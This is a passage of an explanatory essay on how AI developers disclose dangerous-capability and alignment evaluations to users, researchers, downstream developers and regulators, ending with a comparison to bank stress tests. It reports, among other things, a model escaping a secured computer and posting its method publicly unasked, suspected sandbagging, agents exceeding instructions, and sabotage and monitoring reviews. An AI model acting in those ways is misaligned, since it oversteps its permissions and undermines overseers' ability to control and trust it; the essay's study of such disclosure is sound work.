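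The blogger went too far in concluding that Mythos Preview was barely distinguishable from the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models in the second test, and that it could exploit four different flaws while Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit only one. But anyone who had seen only the 72.4% would have badly misjudged how widely the model's skill applied, and Anthropic needed just one chart and a paragraph to prevent that.

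### What specialists get from a long card

Campsie and colleagues say Mowshowitz's reviews of system cards are often book-length. He reconstructs the evidence and caveats for people who will never open the cards themselves, and a detail that looks minor in a card can matter a great deal in his review.

For example, Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview helped people write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. By Mowshowitz's account, protocols averaged about ten critical failures without the model, five with Opus 4.6, and four with Mythos Preview. One critical failure is enough to ruin a protocol. If failures occur at random, an average of four means that the chance of a protocol with none is e^−4, or about 2%. Mowshowitz points out that someone with unlimited attempts might eventually succeed, but he accepts that the true chance could be zero if some failures happen every time.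 Readers could not have made this calculation from a summary that said only that the protocols still contained critical failures.

Specialists can also miss things in a long report. On page 23 of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reports that the model did worse than two older models at designing genetic sequences that evade safety screening. Mowshowitz objects that the next line should have said that Anthropic suspected sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and had investigated. The card has a section on sandbagging in dangerous-capability evaluations, but it starts on page 103. With a cross-reference on page 23, readers could have checked whether that section answered his objection.

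Most people will depend on intermediaries like these. *The Myth, The Model, The Sandwich*, a post on a personal blog, says "almost nobody will open" the Mythos Preview card or a separate 59-page report on alignment risk. Another writer's piece, *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, offers to condense 303 pages, probably the same two documents, into 21 minutes. But intermediaries disagree. Mowshowitz thought releasing the model to everyone would cause chaos, while flyingpenguin called its supposed advance little more than a rounding error. Someone who reads only one of them gets a judgement about Anthropic's honesty along with the facts, and needs the original to separate the two.

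### Can a formula measure readability?

A shorter report would not necessarily be easier to understand. A common measure of difficulty is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

On page 15 of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic writes, "Current risks remain low." The sentence has four words and six syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade level is 0.39 × 4 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59, or about 3.7. By this measure a nine-year-old could read it, though the formula works better on longer passages.

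An adult could easily misunderstand the statement that the risks are low, since it seems to conflict with Anthropic's recent decision to restrict the model because of the damage attackers might do with it. A footnote on the next page partly explains this by giving two definitions of catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the term refers to the most severe harms, such as existential threats. For legal purposes, it also includes incidents on the scale that SB 53 covers, such as one that does $1 billion in damage. Anthropic was discussing its framework, so it presumably meant the first definition. Mowshowitz adds that cyberattacks weren't a major category in the framework. The statement could therefore be true even if the model made billion-dollar cyberattacks much more likely.

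The formula can also reward jargon. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes: "Sonnet 5 poses very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models." With 14 words and 24 syllables, this scores about 10.1. Here is a rough translation for someone who doesn't know what alignment risk is:

> Sonnet 5 is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions, though this is likelier than with previous Sonnet models.

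The translation has 23 words and 41 syllables. It scores about 14.4 on the formula, more than four school years harder than the original, so putting the jargon back would lower the grade.

Neither version explains how low "very low" is. A number or a comparison with a familiar risk would help, but adding either would not raise the formula's score. A caveat also gets the same score on page 1 as on page 200.

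Testing readers directly would be better. A developer could show its summary to a few dozen people outside the field and ask them what the developer concluded, how sure it was, and whether it had ruled out a dangerous ability or only failed to find one. If many wrongly thought "current risks remain low" covered cyberattacks, the developer would know to rewrite that sentence.

### Layers, forms and trading cards

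One remedy is a layered document that starts with a plain summary, then describes each risk more fully, and ends with the evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish something like this. Anthropic's Fable 5 card has a two-page executive summary, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card opens with "the six most important things to know".

OpenAI's list includes at least one unwelcome finding, that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what the user wanted. But it includes no scores from dangerous-capability evaluations. Its only two measurements are about safeguards. The safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before, and OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time to look for ways around them. Readers have to go to section 9 to find out how close the models came to a threshold.

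Layers can also contradict each other. When Anthropic published the Fable 5 card on 9 June, the executive summary described alignment risk as "low", while the body described it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary 16 days later. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating to "low". Someone who had read only the uncorrected June summary would have missed the increase.

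Another remedy is a single page with fixed fields, which the developer fills in for every model. This is what the cyber entry for Mythos Preview might look like, using only pages 47 to 53 of Anthropic's card:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Access for selected partners only |
| Most worrying result | First model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours |
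| Most reassuring result | Failed a simulated attack on an industrial network, and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox |
| Version tested | An early one |
| Main limits | The simulated networks lacked active defences, and the model was still improving when it reached the token limit |

The entry is short enough for almost anyone to read, and it includes two failures that flyingpenguin accuses Anthropic of burying on page 53. If every developer used the same fields, readers could also compare models and notice blanks.

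A fixed form would drop most of the reasoning and anything its designers hadn't thought to ask about. In one test, for instance, a simulated user told an earlier version of Mythos Preview to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. This is among the most alarming incidents in the card, but a form made for test scores would have no place for it. A field for "anything else a reader should know" would help, although the developer would decide what to put there.

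Campsie and colleagues went much further and tried to fit the most useful parts of each release onto a trading card. Their collection, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, has 28 cards modelled on Pokémon cards. The one for GPT-6 Astra gives the model a capability score of 99, a two-sentence description, its benchmark scores, and the length of its system card, about 28,000 words. The cards probably reach people who would never open a system card, and readers can use them to compare models from nine developers in a few minutes.

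Astra's card gives a score of 99.9 for ARC-AGI-3, but the label beside the number doesn't name the harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness. Campsie and colleagues themselves warn that different test conditions can make two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare. A card this small has little room for test conditions, but "62.7 in the Standard harness" would probably have fit.

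## What does each kind of reader need?

How much detail a reader needs depends on what she has to decide. A fact matters to her decision only if learning it could change her choice. So one reader may need only a few sentences, while another could read 200 pages of a system card without finding the number she needs.

The table applies this test to four kinds of reader. Its entries are inferred from what each reader's decision depends on, not from data on what readers use, and the examples are invented.

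| Reader | Decision | Smallest set of facts that could change it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Whether to rely on a model, and how closely to supervise it | How often it went beyond its instructions in tasks like hers, and who ran the test | An agent took unauthorised actions in 30 of 1,000 test tasks, so she makes it ask before sending email |
| Outside researcher | Whether the results support the developer's conclusion | The score and number of questions, the cut-off or baseline, and the elicitation, including how refusals counted | A model scored 46% against a cut-off of 50%, but might have passed without its 80 refusals |
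| Downstream developer | Which safeguards to add, and whether its own changes undo the tested ones | The version tested, and the results with and without each safeguard | The tested filter runs only on the original developer's servers, so a company that hosts the model itself must build its own |
| Regulator | Whether the developer met its duties, and whether to intervene | What the developer promised and published, and what would undermine its case for release | The case for release relies on a filter that the developer has since switched off for some customers |

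### Users and outside researchers

Most of a catastrophic-risk summary can't change what an individual user does. If a model could help someone build a weapon, the user is in the same danger whether or not she uses the model. She might refuse to pay a company she considers reckless, but a credible conclusion about the risk and a comparison with the company's rivals would be more useful for that decision than the model's score on a virology test.

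A reader who decides how much access to give an AI agent needs to know how often it goes beyond its instructions in tests. If it takes an unauthorised action in 3% of tasks and she gives it 20 tasks a day, she should expect about three such actions in a working week. She couldn't tell from a rating of "low risk" whether to expect three a week or three a year.

The 3% is useful to her only if the test resembled her own use. ISED advises evaluators to state whether a test represents a typical user, a specialist or an attacker, and whether it allowed one try or hundreds of rephrased requests.

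An outside researcher needs more detail because she can't know in advance which facts will matter. The facts that mattered were the second success rate (4.4%) in the Firefox test of Claude Mythos Preview, the refusals in one of OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-6 Astra, and the missing human scores in Google's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each dispute depended on one or two facts, but a developer that wants to let researchers check its reasoning has to publish nearly all the facts.

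### Downstream developers

A downstream developer's product is rarely the same as the system the original developer tested. Suppose testers try 1,000 times to get dangerous help from each of three versions of a model. They succeed twice with the released version and its filter, 40 times with the same version without the filter, and 600 times with a helpful-only version. The public summary gives only the first result, 0.2%.

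A company that uses the model through the developer's service, with the filter on, can reasonably rely on the 0.2% figure. If it runs a downloaded copy without the filter, the rate is 4%. If it also trains the model on its own laboratory records, it may accidentally weaken the refusal training, and the rate could be anywhere between 4% and 60%. The company can't choose its safeguards sensibly unless it knows which version and configuration produced the 0.2%.

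The original developer can't test every product built on its model, so the downstream developer must test its own changes. AISI points to advice from Singapore's AI Safety Institute on testing a whole AI system rather than the model alone, including how to identify relevant risks and build realistic test environments. The original developer's results would still help the downstream developer decide where to start.

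EU law requires providers to give downstream developers little of this. The European Commission's *Recital 101*, from the preamble to the AI Act, acknowledges that these developers need "a good understanding of the models and their capabilities". But the minimum list of information they must receive, in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, covers such things as intended tasks, acceptable uses, number of parameters, input size, licence and training data. It doesn't include evaluation results, risk findings or a description of safeguards, though providers can add these.

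The Code of Practice's separate transparency chapter, reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), goes further. Companies that sign it must update their documentation for new versions and keep the old documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. They must also answer downstream developers' requests for more information about capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days, if the developers need it to build their product or comply with the Act. Signatories can still protect trade secrets.

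A downstream developer could use this right to ask how a model performed without its filter. She is much more likely to ask if she knows someone ran that test. A public summary that lists every configuration tested would therefore help her even if it omits some of the scores.

The chapter exempts many free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk, although these are the models that downstream developers can change most freely. If a company changes a model so much that it legally becomes the provider of the new version, its commitments under the chapter cover only the change. The company would have to document its own training, but might never learn how the original model had performed without safeguards.

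### What regulators receive in confidence

The AI Office gets much of the information that downstream developers lack. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires the Model Report to describe how risks and safeguards differ between versions of a model, and to compare the risks with safeguards in place to those of the fully elicited model.

The company must report all relevant evaluation results and the methods behind them, justify its decision in detail, explain its safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The last item resembles the statement of what would have changed the conclusion, which Reed and colleagues didn't find in any of the three public reports they graded.

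The AI Office also receives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five may not be enough to reveal a problem. In the invented virology test, the model refused in 80 of 1,000 attempts, so the chance that five random transcripts include at least one refusal is 1 − 0.92^5, or about 34%. With 30 transcripts, the chance is about 92%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and an official who had read how the company scored refusals would know to do so.

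Companies still write these reports themselves, and smaller companies may include less detail. But since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

California's Office of Emergency Services receives much less. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, large developers must send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. These could cover the risk that a model doing research inside the company gets around its overseers. Developers send the summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. The Act doesn't define "summary", either for this duty or for the duty to publish summaries.

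Developers submit their internal-use summaries through a confidential portal, which Cal OES describes in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, and the Act exempts them from public records requests. Safety incident reports are also exempt, but according to CalMatters (2025) they will go to legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions. The Act's clause on sharing reports doesn't mention the summaries. The office must also review developers' incident reports and, from 2027, produce an anonymised yearly report about them, but the Act requires neither for the summaries.

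This secrecy matters most for models that a company uses but hasn't released, since SB 53 requires no public report on them. A confidential summary may be the only account of such a model's risks that any outsider sees. The ban on materially misleading statements seems to apply to these summaries, since it isn't limited to public statements, but few people would be able to notice a breach.

### Why regulators still need the public version

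When California officials look at a release, they have little to start from besides the public summary. Unlike a regulator with a full Model Report, they may have no confidential account of the tests behind the release, because the Act doesn't require one. Developers must keep any information they redact for five years, but an official needs some reason to ask for it.

In the EU, publication lets specialists outside the AI Office find mistakes. An official might not realise that a developer had used the easier form of SecureBio's virology test. SecureBio would recognise the problem immediately, but only if the public summary named the form.

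Officials can also compare the public version with the confidential one. If the company listed 80 refusals in the Model Report but wrote in the public summary only that the model "performed below expert level", an official who read both could ask why it had left out the refusals.

Companies can fairly object that documents written for different readers will differ, and that lawyers may make the public one blander if officials search it for discrepancies. A regulator could reduce this problem by ignoring differences in detail and pursuing only omissions that would change a reader's conclusion.

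### Three audiences in the Canadian guidance

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance, published by ISED, also recommends giving different readers different amounts of detail. It distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers or system owners, who may need to know about specific vulnerabilities.

These groups reflect how much sensitive information each can safely receive, so they don't match the four decisions. For example, the public includes both a worried user and a virologist who wants to check a developer's reasoning. A downstream developer might count as a system owner, but would have to persuade the original developer of that.

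For every evaluation, the guidance proposes that evaluators share at least:

- the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to;
- what they measured and how;
- the model or system they tested, and its settings;
- the limits and uncertainty of the results;
- any conflicts of interest.

The last item takes one sentence and may be the most useful for an ordinary user. She probably can't judge whether 50,000 tokens per attempt was a fair limit, but she can understand that the company selling the model also ran and graded the test. The guidance also recommends that disclosure be proportionate to a system's risk and potential impact, which would mean more disclosure for the models in catastrophic-risk assessments than for most others. These are arguments about good practice, and the guidance doesn't report any test of whether readers understand or use the information.

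### One record with two views

*Evaluation Cards* comes closer to measuring what readers need. A large group of researchers in academia and industry released it in June 2026 as a working tool. It collects existing test results and benchmark descriptions and flags what is missing, without requiring developers to fill in another form. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results, according to the paper's abstract (the body gives 101,955 results).

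For each result, the tool shows whether someone else could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with scores from other sources. Readers can see this information in a research view or in a summary view for regulators and other non-technical readers. The research view lists each missing setting, such as the temperature (which controls how much a model's answers vary) or the limit on answer length. The summary view replaces the list with the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

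That translation is easy to read but not quite accurate, because neither temperature nor a length limit is part of the prompt. An official who relied on it might ask the developer for the wrong thing. She could find the missing settings by switching views, which is a good reason to link both versions to the same record.

The researchers based the two views partly on interviews with 12 people between February and April 2026, although the paper gives the number as ten in some places. Nearly all the technical evaluators were concerned about whether others could reproduce a result. All the policy interviewees brought up who had reported it, and said policymakers need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical details.

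This is useful but limited evidence about what such readers say they need. The researchers recruited people through their own networks, mostly in North America, and no interviewee's job description mentions enforcing a law or choosing an AI product for a business. One interviewee thought the tool saved a "huge" amount of time, but the study didn't measure whether either view led to better decisions. It therefore can't show whether Stein-Perlman is right to doubt that governments use test results much.

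### What the database lacks

The tool's creators also found that 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in their collected results lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. Every result from tests of agents lacked the required information on the plan and limits for the run.

Developers' own reports left out more than outsiders' reports. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs in the database with results from both, developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while outsiders' entries contained 16.6% on average. Readers also seldom have a second source, because 98.2% of pairs had results from only one party. Of the 181 sets of scores that could be compared across organisations, 94 differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold.

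Downstream developers need to know exactly which version of a model a result applies to. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the database lists Hugging Face's score for Llama 3.2 as 20.9% and Arcadia Impact's as 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the scores may belong to different models. A developer who saw only the name "Llama 3.2" couldn't tell which score applied to her copy.

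Some of these gaps may come from the database rather than the original reports. The median benchmark's documentation was only 10.7% complete, but the database had a detailed description for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with such a description scored 93% for completeness and the others 11%. The low median may therefore mostly reflect descriptions missing from the database, not what the benchmarks' creators published. The software also matched benchmark names correctly in only 77.4% of a sample, so some apparent disagreements may come from comparing different tests.

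The counts cover AI testing in general, and the tool lacks information that a reader interested in catastrophic risk would need. It doesn't assess whether a score is acceptable under a safety threshold, which is much of what a regulator has to decide.

The creators also warn of "safetywashing", in which developers present a high completeness score as evidence that a test was good. They deliberately left out letter grades and pass marks, but admit they can't fully prevent this misunderstanding.

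## What may be withheld, and who can vouch for it?

Some of what testers record would be dangerous to publish, and some would be useful to a competitor. A developer has four good reasons for leaving details out of a public summary, but each reason covers only certain facts:

| Reason | Details it can cover | Details it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The pathogen in a question, a working protocol, a prompt that gets past the safeguards | The number of questions, the experts' average, the cut-off |
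| Spoiled tests | The questions and answers, the result for each question | The answer format, the number of attempts, how graders worked |
| Trade secrets | The code of a harness, the exact prompts, training methods | Which tools the model had, the token limit, how refusals counted |
| Security | How the company protects its models from theft, what its monitors look for | Whether the filters were on during a test |

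Publishing a sample size endangers no one, and testers can protect a private test without hiding much about it. SecureBio keeps some of its questions from everyone outside the organisation and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. A model that does much better on the rest may have seen them in training. SecureBio also adds canary strings, which are distinctive text that makes leaked copies easier to find, and gives developers only summary statistics so that they can't train a model for particular questions. The same concern about training would justify withholding the result for each question in the invented virology test, but the developer could still publish one score for the 20 most worrying questions and another for the other 80.

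Security is harder to apply as a reason for withholding details. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommends that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, a coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. Someone trying to avoid detection could use the 10% figure, but readers need it to judge how much the monitoring would catch.

### California's redaction rule

SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish to comply with section 22757.12, which requires risk summaries. According to AGORA's copy, subdivision (f) allows redactions that are "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with state or federal law. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit, and keep the unredacted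 information for five years.

This list does not include the risk that publishing a test's questions would spoil the test. A developer could perhaps redact questions it wrote itself as trade secrets. But the Act mentions only the developer's own trade secrets, so the developer would probably need another ground, such as public safety, to redact a question from SecureBio's private tests.

The larger problem is that a summary that never mentions a fact contains no redaction to explain. Here are two ways to report the refusals in the invented virology test:

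> The model refused to answer in [redacted] of 1,000 attempts. We removed the number to protect trade secrets.

> The model performed below expert level.

Someone who reads the first version knows that the model refused some questions and can ask why the number is a trade secret. Under the redaction rule, a developer that publishes the second version doesn't have to explain anything or keep a record of the number. The rule gives developers a reason to omit an awkward fact instead of blacking it out. Every summary leaves things out, so legislators could hardly demand an explanation for each omission unless they first listed what a summary must contain.

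### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has proposed who should see which details of a biological evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* has three tiers:

1. The public gets the research question, the general method, the models tested, the participants' expertise, a sample question without hazardous details, the main findings and the limitations.
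2. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers, also get full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and details of elicitation.
3. Only those responsible for guarding against the risks, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency, get specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets.

An item can change tiers depending on the results. For example, the Forum would not publicly name a model if the evaluation revealed a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. It suggests sharing such weaknesses more widely once the developer has fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months.

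The first tier includes a fair amount of detail, such as models' accuracy on benchmarks and the developer's overall risk rating. Meta's card for Llama 4 gave no biology scores, so it would have fallen well short of this tier.

Outside readers have more reason to object to the second tier, because it contains the detailed interpretation of results. The public could learn that a model scored 46% and that the developer rated the risk as medium, but little about how the developer got from the score to the rating. Stein-Perlman couldn't find that step in OpenAI's report on o3. McCaslin and colleagues say that public information about how results inform decisions is crucial for building trust in AI development.

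The Forum does allow some interpretation in public "at a high level", and its caution is sometimes justified. A full explanation of why a model falls short could show an attacker which part of the work still needs a human expert. But stating what would have changed the developer's conclusion rarely carries that risk. Trade secrets are also a poor reason to keep the interpretation from the public, since the second tier includes rival developers.

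Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish details of their elicitation, but there was too little consensus to put these in the first tier. The Forum suggests that developers might publish general information, such as how many hours they spent on elicitation or whether the model had tools.

Some experts also want developers to disclose more about every item when they claim that a model lacks an ability. This makes sense, because the details are less likely to be dangerous if the claim is true, and outsiders need them to check the claim. The Forum adds that if a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall risk level.

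### What an evaluator must disclose

When a developer can't publish a fact, an independent party can examine it and publish an attestation, a statement of whether the fact affects the conclusion. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR attests that, except where noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Readers get this assurance without learning what the companies withheld.

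An attestation is worth little if the evaluator would have approved anything. To judge that, readers need to know what the evaluator could see, how much time it had, who paid it, what conflicts of interest it had, and whether the developer could edit or block its statement.

Evaluators have often left this out. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard list of such facts and checks 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 against it. Only 7 specified the evaluators' access or resources, such as computing power and time. Only 3 described how the evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and even these mostly covered the people who had provided human baselines. All three came from developers, and none of the seven reports by METR, Apollo Research (another testing organisation) and government institutes included this information.

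A zero means that a report omitted the information, which doesn't show that the evaluator had a conflict. The reports are also old, and evaluators have since written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. SecureBio helped to write it and has published an account of how it applies the standard:

- It discloses which versions of the model it tested and when, and states whether its access was insufficient.
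- It discloses whether the developer funded the work, and never accepts funding that depends on the results.
- It controls the methods, the analysis and the text of its own reports.
- Developers can ask it to redact confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable results.
- If it redacts anything, it states whether this materially affects its conclusions.

In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio says it had access from 2 to 9 April 2026 and that three of its experts spent about 22 hours questioning the model. It did not systematically test whether users could get around the safeguards, and says it is therefore uncertain how well they would hold up. From the hours reported, a reader can see that a determined attacker could easily spend longer than SecureBio did. Three months later, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) disclosed that Sol had refused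 only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models. Publishing such an unflattering result about a company that gives it access is some evidence of SecureBio's independence.

For the invented virology test, an attestation could be as short as this:

> We read all 1,000 transcripts, the questions and the answer key over ten working days in March 2026. The developer paid our costs regardless of our findings. One of our four reviewers worked there until 2024. The developer could ask us to remove hazardous or confidential details but could not change our conclusions. We agree that the questions are too hazardous to publish, but we disagree that the result rules out expert-level troubleshooting, because the model refused in 80 attempts and might otherwise have reached the cut-off.

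Readers would learn that the developer's conclusion was doubtful without seeing a single question.

### Evaluators who want to be invited back

Disclosure rules can miss important conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could meet the standard while one of its staff was considering an offer from the company under test. He also objects that the evaluators' donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

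His objection about future access is the hardest to answer. An evaluator that criticises a developer may not get to test its next model, which gives the evaluator a reason to be gentle even if it takes no money. METR, for instance, accepts no compensation for its evaluations and reviews, but companies have given it access and tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls the relationship between evaluators and companies "a lopsided power dynamic".

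Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund. That would make evaluators less dependent on any one company's money, but they would still depend on each company for access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators and the developer agree on access rights beforehand, so that the developer is less able to restrict access after the evaluators find something worrying. Using several evaluators would also help. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to do this and to let evaluators publish their disagreements with each other and with company staff.

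### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Since October 2025, METR has published reviews of risk reports that Anthropic wrote about its own models. Anthropic blacked out five passages in one of its reports, which assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* explains that the company redacted text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that was commercially sensitive and of too little public benefit.

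METR read all five passages and concluded that publishing them would have harmed Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released some of one passage. METR also found that one passage labelled as intellectual property contained none, but was commercially sensitive. This distinction could matter if SB 53 applied to the report, because the Act's grounds for withholding information include trade secrets but not commercial sensitivity in general.

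METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the facts it shared only in private messages, which left the same gap as SB 53's redaction rule. One of these facts was that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Readers know this only because METR included it in the review.

A second review shows more clearly what an outsider can find. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff members, and wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold of replacing an entry-level researcher.

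For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR had access between 6 March and 27 April to a private supplement containing the survey questions, details of Anthropic's follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating research. Anthropic also sent examples of the model's mistakes. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the private evidence out of the public report.

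The main disagreement was about the survey. Five participants at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR called Anthropic's statement "not accurate". After the follow-up, the other 15 participants put the chance that the model met the threshold below 50%.

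Even those 15 answers revealed little, because the lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen the same option as someone who thought it was 1%. METR also worried that the wording of the form and the selective follow-up might have encouraged reassuring answers, and it objected that AI could dangerously accelerate research without automating all of it.

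METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any risky field of research. METR (2026) states in its published summary that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the report. An attestation should therefore state separately whether the evaluator agrees with the conclusion and whether the developer's evidence supports it. Reporting only that METR agreed the risk was very low would have been accurate, but it would have left out the most important criticism.

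Little of what METR revealed seems sensitive. The wording of a staff questionnaire wouldn't help an attacker or a rival much, so Anthropic could have printed it in the report.

Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked both reviews before publication. METR reworded one minor point in the sabotage review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and Anthropic removed nothing from the other. But Anthropic could have vetoed either review, a power METR wants to remove in future. If evaluators rejected four of ten risk reports and the developers vetoed three of those four reviews, the public would see six approvals and one rejection. Anthropic reduced this problem by allowing METR to say publicly that each review was under way, so people could have noticed if one had never appeared.

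Outside review of these reports is still largely voluntary. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report but had not, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In September, Anthropic and five other companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but NPR reports that the pledge is voluntary.

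## What does the publication of bank stress tests show?

Banking supervisors have published risk assessments of large, opaque companies since 2009. They have tried several levels of detail, and economists have measured how investors reacted to some of the published results.

A stress test estimates whether a bank could survive a bad recession. The supervisor describes a hypothetical recession, with falling house prices and rising unemployment, for example. Supervisors or the banks then estimate how much each bank would lose and earn during the recession, and how much capital it would have left. Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first. Supervisors express it as a percentage of the bank's assets, counting risky assets more heavily than safe ones.

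Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and €9 billion of capital, a ratio of 9%. In the test's imaginary recession, it earns €7 billion before losses of €10 billion. If we ignore tax and changes in its assets, it ends with €6 billion of capital, a ratio of 6%, and passes if the pass mark is 5%.

### Three tests and what supervisors published

*The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) reported results for each of the 19 largest US banks. Supervisors normally kept such findings confidential, but hoped that publishing them would reduce uncertainty and restore confidence during the financial crisis. They estimated that the banks would lose $599.2 billion over two years, including 9.1% of their loans, a higher loss rate than at the worst point of the 1930s. Ten banks needed a total of $74.6 billion in extra capital.

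The supervisors had explained their method two weeks earlier, and for each bank they published estimated losses and loss rates by type of loan. An outsider could use these figures to challenge the results. For instance, the estimated loss rate on first mortgages was 11.9% at Wells Fargo but 6.8% at Bank of America. An analyst who thought Bank of America's mortgages were as bad as Wells Fargo's could work out that the supervisors had underestimated Bank of America's losses by about $17 billion.

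Schuermann (2016) argues in *Stress Testing in Wartime and in Peacetime* that this much detail was necessary because investors distrusted supervisors as well as banks and needed to be able to "check the supervisors' math". By November 2009, the ten banks had added more than $77 billion of common equity, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2009). Schuermann notes that only one of them, GMAC, had to draw on the government fund available to help them.

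The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) coordinated a test of 91 banks the following year. Its *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) reported that seven banks fell short of the required capital, by €3.5 billion in total. Banks and national supervisors published individual results, along with details of each bank's holdings of European government debt, investors' main worry at the time.

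The European Banking Authority, which succeeded CEBS, disclosed far more in the next test. Petrella and Resti (2013), in *Supervisors as information producers*, count about 3,400 data points for each of 90 banks, or about 306,000 in total. The Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) lists eight banks with a combined capital shortfall of €2.5 billion.

| | US, 2009 | Europe, 2010 | Europe, 2011 |
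|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 19 | 91 | 90 |
| Published for each bank | Losses and loss rates by type of loan, income, extra capital needed | Capital ratios and holdings of government debt | About 3,400 data points |
| Banks that fell short | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Total shortfall | $74.6 billion | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |

The tests used different pass marks and definitions of capital, so their totals aren't strictly comparable. But the test with the most data found the smallest shortfall, and investors had good reason to doubt that result.

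### Banks that passed and then needed help

Within months of the 2010 test, a separate exercise found that Ireland's four largest banks needed €24 billion, almost seven times the shortfall that CEBS had reported for all of Europe. Schuermann writes that all four had passed in 2010, but the Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011) mentions only two. The lower figure is more likely to be right, since even the 2011 test included just three Irish banks. Either way, a reader who relied on the 2010 results would have been badly misled.

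The 2010 stress test assumed a mild recession, in which the EU's economy stood still in the first year and shrank by 0.4% in the second. It had shrunk by 4.2% in 2009. The test also assumed that no European government would default. CEBS disclosed this on page 18 of its report but did not mention it in the executive summary, which described a "sovereign risk shock". According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the banks marked down only the government debt they held for trading, and most of their government debt was not held for trading.

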